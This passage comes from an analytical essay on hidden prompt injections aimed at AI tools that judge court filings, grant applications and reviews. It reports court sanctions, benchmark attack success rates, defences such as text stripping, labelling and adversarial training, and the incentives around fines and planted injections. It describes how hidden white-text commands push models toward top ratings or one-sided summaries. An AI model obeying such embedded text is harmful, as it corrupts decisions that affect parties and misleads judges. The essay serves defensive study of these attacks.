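The defendant normally contests a claim, so the more likely target was software used by the employer's lawyers, although the court thought the text could also have biased a draft judgment. Targeting the opponent is itself a serious threat, because a naive assessor relies on the opponent to produce what the first party left out. An injection that makes the opponent's reply superficial would remove that protection.

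The employer never responded, and the court partly upheld the claim. It fined the lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250 or $16,000, which is half the legal maximum. It did not fine the client, who lacked the technical knowledge and had no access to the drafting.

Sagin says the judge found the text, while Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, says it was detected by Galileu, the AI tool the judge was using. Zeller adds, citing the news outlet G1, that Galileu raised an alert and automatically stopped processing the suspicious content. If so, automatic detection can work on a real filing, at least against a crude attempt.

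More cases followed in Brazil. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). The same month, the bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated a similar allegation (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). Maia (2026) reports that a Supreme Court justice fined another lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection, in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*.

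Court administrators have also responded to hidden prompts. A technical note from the Minas Gerais judiciary, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), classifies them as a new form of bad-faith litigation. Cardozo and Silva (2026) report in *Nota Técnica 24/2026* that the courts of Acre have adopted that note and a security protocol against prompt injection.

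None of this reveals how common hidden instructions are, because a court learns only about those that somebody finds.

### How often hidden instructions work

Researchers have studied attacks on LLM judges for several years, though not very systematically. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail. They found significant vulnerabilities and noted that earlier surveys of LLM judges had mostly mentioned attacks only in passing.

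The most relevant measurements come from *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well injected requests work in long documents. It cites news reports from 2025 that some researchers had hidden requests for high ratings in papers sent for peer review. In the tests, a model reviewed 100 artificial papers and screened 100 artificial résumés, with and without an injected request. An attack succeeded if the model rated the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, or shortlisted the candidate. The table gives the range of results across six simple attacks.

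| Model | Papers rated 8 or 9, no injection | Papers rated 8 or 9, injection | Résumés shortlisted, no injection | Résumés shortlisted, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 88–96% | 5% | 93–98% |
| Apertus-8B | 3% | 77–92% | 7% | 85–95% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3% | 81–94% | 6% | 89–97% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4% | 79–93% | 5% | 87–96% |

Each figure is based on 100 documents, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The attacks worked less often when the model was summarising email or reviewing code, but the most effective one still succeeded 70% to 91% of the time.

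Placing the injection at the beginning, middle or end of the document made little difference. A single injection could also achieve several goals, such as a high rating and a review that listed no weaknesses. An injection could therefore still soften the criticism from a system like the AAAI's, which writes reviews but gives no scores.

Even rare injections can make a high score much less informative. Suppose 1% of 1,000 papers contain an injection that always works, and the model gives a top rating to 3% of the rest. It would then give top ratings to 10 papers with injections and about 30 without, so hidden text would account for about a quarter of its top ratings.

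These models are all small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an organisation that used AI to judge important cases would probably choose a much stronger one. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested better-defended models in *SecPO*, although as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, rather than as judges. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, a medium-sized model, to resist injections. Attacks then succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, even when the attacker could make 800 attempts at each. In this test, the model was about as secure as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has several proprietary defences.

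The 8.8% result is far better than the results for the small models, but it is still about one task in eleven. A party to a dispute would not normally get 800 attempts at the real assessor, but it could make them in private if it had a copy of the model. This is another drawback of announcing in advance exactly which model will decide.

In informal tests by lawyers, some models quickly flagged the hidden text but others did not, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026).

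### Removing what people cannot see

The simplest defence is to give the model only what a person would see. In Bicakci's design for grant agencies, software scans every layer of a file, including comments, metadata and revision history, and keeps only the readable text and section structure. It stores digital fingerprints of the original and the cleaned version, so an auditor can check that nobody altered either. It also records anything suspicious in a report instead of silently deleting it.

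The court of Rondônia lists converting files to plain text among its protective measures. Conversion makes white text visible to anyone who looks at the result, but it still passes that text to the model. A safer method, as Sagin notes, is to turn each page into an image and have software read the image, although few systems do this when a file already contains text.

Removing invisible text does not stop an instruction printed in ordinary black type on page 37 of a long exhibit, because the model can follow visible instructions too. Hiding an instruction only keeps people from noticing it. Removing invisible text can also delete innocent material, such as image descriptions for blind readers. A record of the deletions lets a party object if the software removes something that matters.

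### Separating instructions from documents

Developers can also put the operator's instructions and the parties' documents in separately labelled messages. Well-written software prevents text in a document from changing its own label, but developers still have to train the model to treat text according to its label. Labelling is easier in disputes than in many other settings because the operator knows that everything from a party should be labelled untrusted.

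Sagin recommends adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to treat the document as material to analyze and never as instructions. He calls this simple but effective. The sentence is easy to add, but the model can fail to follow it, as it can with any other instruction.

Training goes further. Chen and colleagues start from a definition of ideal behaviour:

answer to a file with an injection = original model's answer to the same file without it.

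Nobody has a model that always behaves this way. But the trainers insert the injections themselves, so they have the clean file and can see how the original model answers it. They train the new model to give those same answers when it sees the injected file. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, also rewarded safe answers, but it kept the model close to the original's behaviour on the injected file, which the trainers wanted to remove. Chen and colleagues also trained against much stronger attacks, and their model performed about as well as the original on ordinary tasks.

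Meta-SecAlign shows that a good test result can mislead. Attack success rates against it were near zero on earlier benchmarks, which mostly used short texts, but one of the simple attacks succeeded every time on the artificial papers in LongPIBench. Chen and colleagues measured a 78.8% attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign in the test where the rate against their own model was 8.8%. An operator should therefore test a defence on files as long as those it will receive, and against attackers who know about the defence.

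A model that reached the ideal, answering exactly as if the injection were absent, would write the same report on an honest party as on one that had tried to manipulate it. The operator would need a separate detector to learn of the attempt.

### Detectors, panels and human readers

A detector can search for invisible text or for sentences that read like commands. Bicakci's design does both, but the search for commands would raise many false alarms in legal briefs, where lawyers constantly tell the court what to do. Suppose 50 of 10,000 filings contain an injection, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the filings without one. Only 45 of its roughly 145 alarms would be genuine. An alarm is therefore reason enough for a person to look at the file, but it doesn't establish misconduct.

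Taking a majority vote among several models can be less safe than relying on one. If an injection works on each of three models 93% of the time, independently, it works on a majority of them 99% of the time. If the rate for each model is 10%, the rate for the majority drops to 3%. Voting therefore helps only when each model usually resists the injection, and it helps less if the models tend to fail on the same text. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the same kinds of attack worked on all five models in the table.

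A panel may be more useful for flagging suspicious files. An operator could run the same model twice, once on all the text stored in a file and once on images of its pages, and have a person investigate if the verdicts differ. This would catch hidden text that changes the verdict, but not a visible instruction that appears in both versions.

Brazilian courts rely mainly on human review as their defence. National rules require a judge to review any AI output critically and remain responsible for the decision. Sagin concludes from the public documentation that most court systems depend on such oversight and on logs rather than on filters. The Connecticut case shows that a careful reader can find hidden text without software.

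But Spader was reading the filings themselves. A judge who reads only an AI summary may see a smooth, one-sided account and have no reason to suspect it. Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned about this a year earlier, according to Techdirt. Human review works best when the reviewer reads at least part of the original file before seeing the model's draft, or compares the two closely afterwards.

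### Whether an injection should count against the case

If someone finds a hidden instruction in the builder's file, the operator should remove it and run the assessor again on the clean version. It is less obvious whether the assessor should also consider the builder's claim less likely to be true.

Parties with weak cases have more to gain from an injection. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000, and a party normally wins 20% of the time with a weak case and 90% of the time with a strong one. An injection guarantees victory if nobody finds it. There is a 30% chance that someone does, in which case the party pays a fine and the assessor decides the case on its merits. The table shows the average gain from attempting an injection.

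| Fine if found | Weak case | Strong case | Who would try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $56,000 | $7,000 | Both |
| $10,000 | $53,000 | $4,000 | Both |
| $50,000 | $41,000 | −$8,000 | Only parties with weak cases |
| $200,000 | −$4,000 | −$53,000 | Neither |

The penalty for hiding instructions in a document affects what they reveal about a party's case. If the fine is so low that everyone tries it, finding hidden instructions reveals nothing about the strength of the case. A moderate fine deters only parties with strong cases, so hidden instructions are strong evidence of a weak case. If the fine is high enough to deter anyone who judges the risk correctly, the remaining attempts come from people who misjudge it, treat the attempt as a joke or want to frame somebody else.

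If the only penalty for hiding instructions were automatically losing the case, that would do little to deter the parties most tempted to try. A party with a weak case would still gain $50,000 on average, because it had little chance of winning anyway, while a party with a strong case would lose $20,000.

Real parties do not calculate this neatly, but the general tendency is plausible. The inference depends on how much more often parties with weak cases hide instructions than parties with strong ones, even if both rarely do it. If 2% of parties with weak cases and 0.5% of those with strong ones hide instructions, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of weakness, and an assessor who started at even odds should put the chance of a strong case at 20%. The Connecticut plaintiff fits the pattern, since he was trying to reverse a ruling he had lost. The Brazilian claim partly succeeded, though nobody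 had contested it.

There are several reasons not to apply a ratio of 4 directly. An injection is evidence about what its author believed, much as Bull and Watson's defendant reveals something by choosing to show a video. That belief adds information only if the author knew something the file does not show. The builder's apparent lack of confidence should hardly matter if a complete set of delivery notes proves that the builder finished the work, but it should matter much more if the claim depends on the builder's unsupported word about a conversation.

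Also, the party may not have written the hidden text. In Parauapebas, the lawyers wrote it, and the court found that the client could not have known how to do so. The text was at most evidence of what the lawyers thought about the claim. If a lawyer puts the same line into every filing, it is not evidence about any particular client.

A hidden instruction can be good evidence that its author is willing to deceive. An assessor could reasonably check that party's other documents more thoroughly, since someone who hides instructions may also be more willing to forge an invoice. If the documents pass, the assessor can give them their normal weight. This takes the deception into account without guessing how much to mark down the party's case.

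The Connecticut and Parauapebas courts both separated the penalty from the merits. Spader inferred a malicious purpose from the hiding, because the plaintiff could have addressed AI readers openly, but he used the inference to decide on a sanction and let the lawsuit continue. The Brazilian court fined the lawyers and still awarded their client part of the claim. Otherwise, people with valid claims could lose them because of a lawyer's misconduct.

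Bicakci's design instead records an attempted injection as a scored attribute of the evaluation, and a human panel then makes the funding decision. This seems more appropriate for grants than for a contract dispute. A funding agency is deciding whom to trust with money, so an applicant's honesty is directly relevant. A party's honesty is less directly relevant when an arbitrator has to decide whether somebody built a wall.

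### When somebody plants an injection

If finding an injection in a party's filing damages that party's case, its opponent has a reason to plant one. Parties often file documents that came from someone else, including contracts that both sides edited and records that the opponent supplied. As the Connecticut court observed, an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could all carry hidden text. The owner might send the builder a site report with a hidden line that favours the builder, then report the line after the builder files the document.

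Genuine injections are meant to go unnoticed, but someone who plants one to frame the party that files the document needs it to be found. Planted injections should therefore make up a larger share of discovered injections than of all injections. Suppose there are 100 genuine injections and 10 planted ones. If the usual checks find 30% of the genuine ones, and 95% of the planted ones come to light, about a quarter of the discovered injections will be planted. If better checks find 90% of the genuine ones, that share falls to about a tenth. Better detection therefore also makes it safer to blame the party that filed the document.

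An assessor should be more suspicious that a hidden line was planted if it is unusually easy to find or if the opponent was the first to report it. Neither fact proves that it was planted, since many genuine attempts are clumsy and opponents have an honest reason to check each other's filings. A digital fingerprint taken when the document arrives can show that nobody altered it afterwards, but not who added the line before then. To find that out, the assessor would need earlier copies or the file's editing history, which is why Sagin advises anyone who receives a suspicious document to keep the original and ask for an expert examination.

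The penalty affects how attractive it is to frame an opponent. Suppose the builder has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 from the owner. If the assessor automatically rejects the claim of any party whose file contains an injection, an owner who successfully plants one in the builder's file saves $60,000 on average. If the assessor instead removes the text, decides the claim on the remaining evidence and fines only a person it finds responsible after a hearing, the owner gains little by planting it. The incentive also depends on who receives the fine. In the Parauapebas case, the money went to the federal government, so the other side gained nothing from it.

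A hearing protects honest parties, but it can expose the assessor to the text it should ignore. A human judge who has read a hidden instruction cannot forget it and may unintentionally hold it against the party. With an LLM judge, the operator can avoid this by giving the cleaned file to a fresh copy of the model that isn't told about the injection, while a person separately decides who planted it and what the penalty should be.
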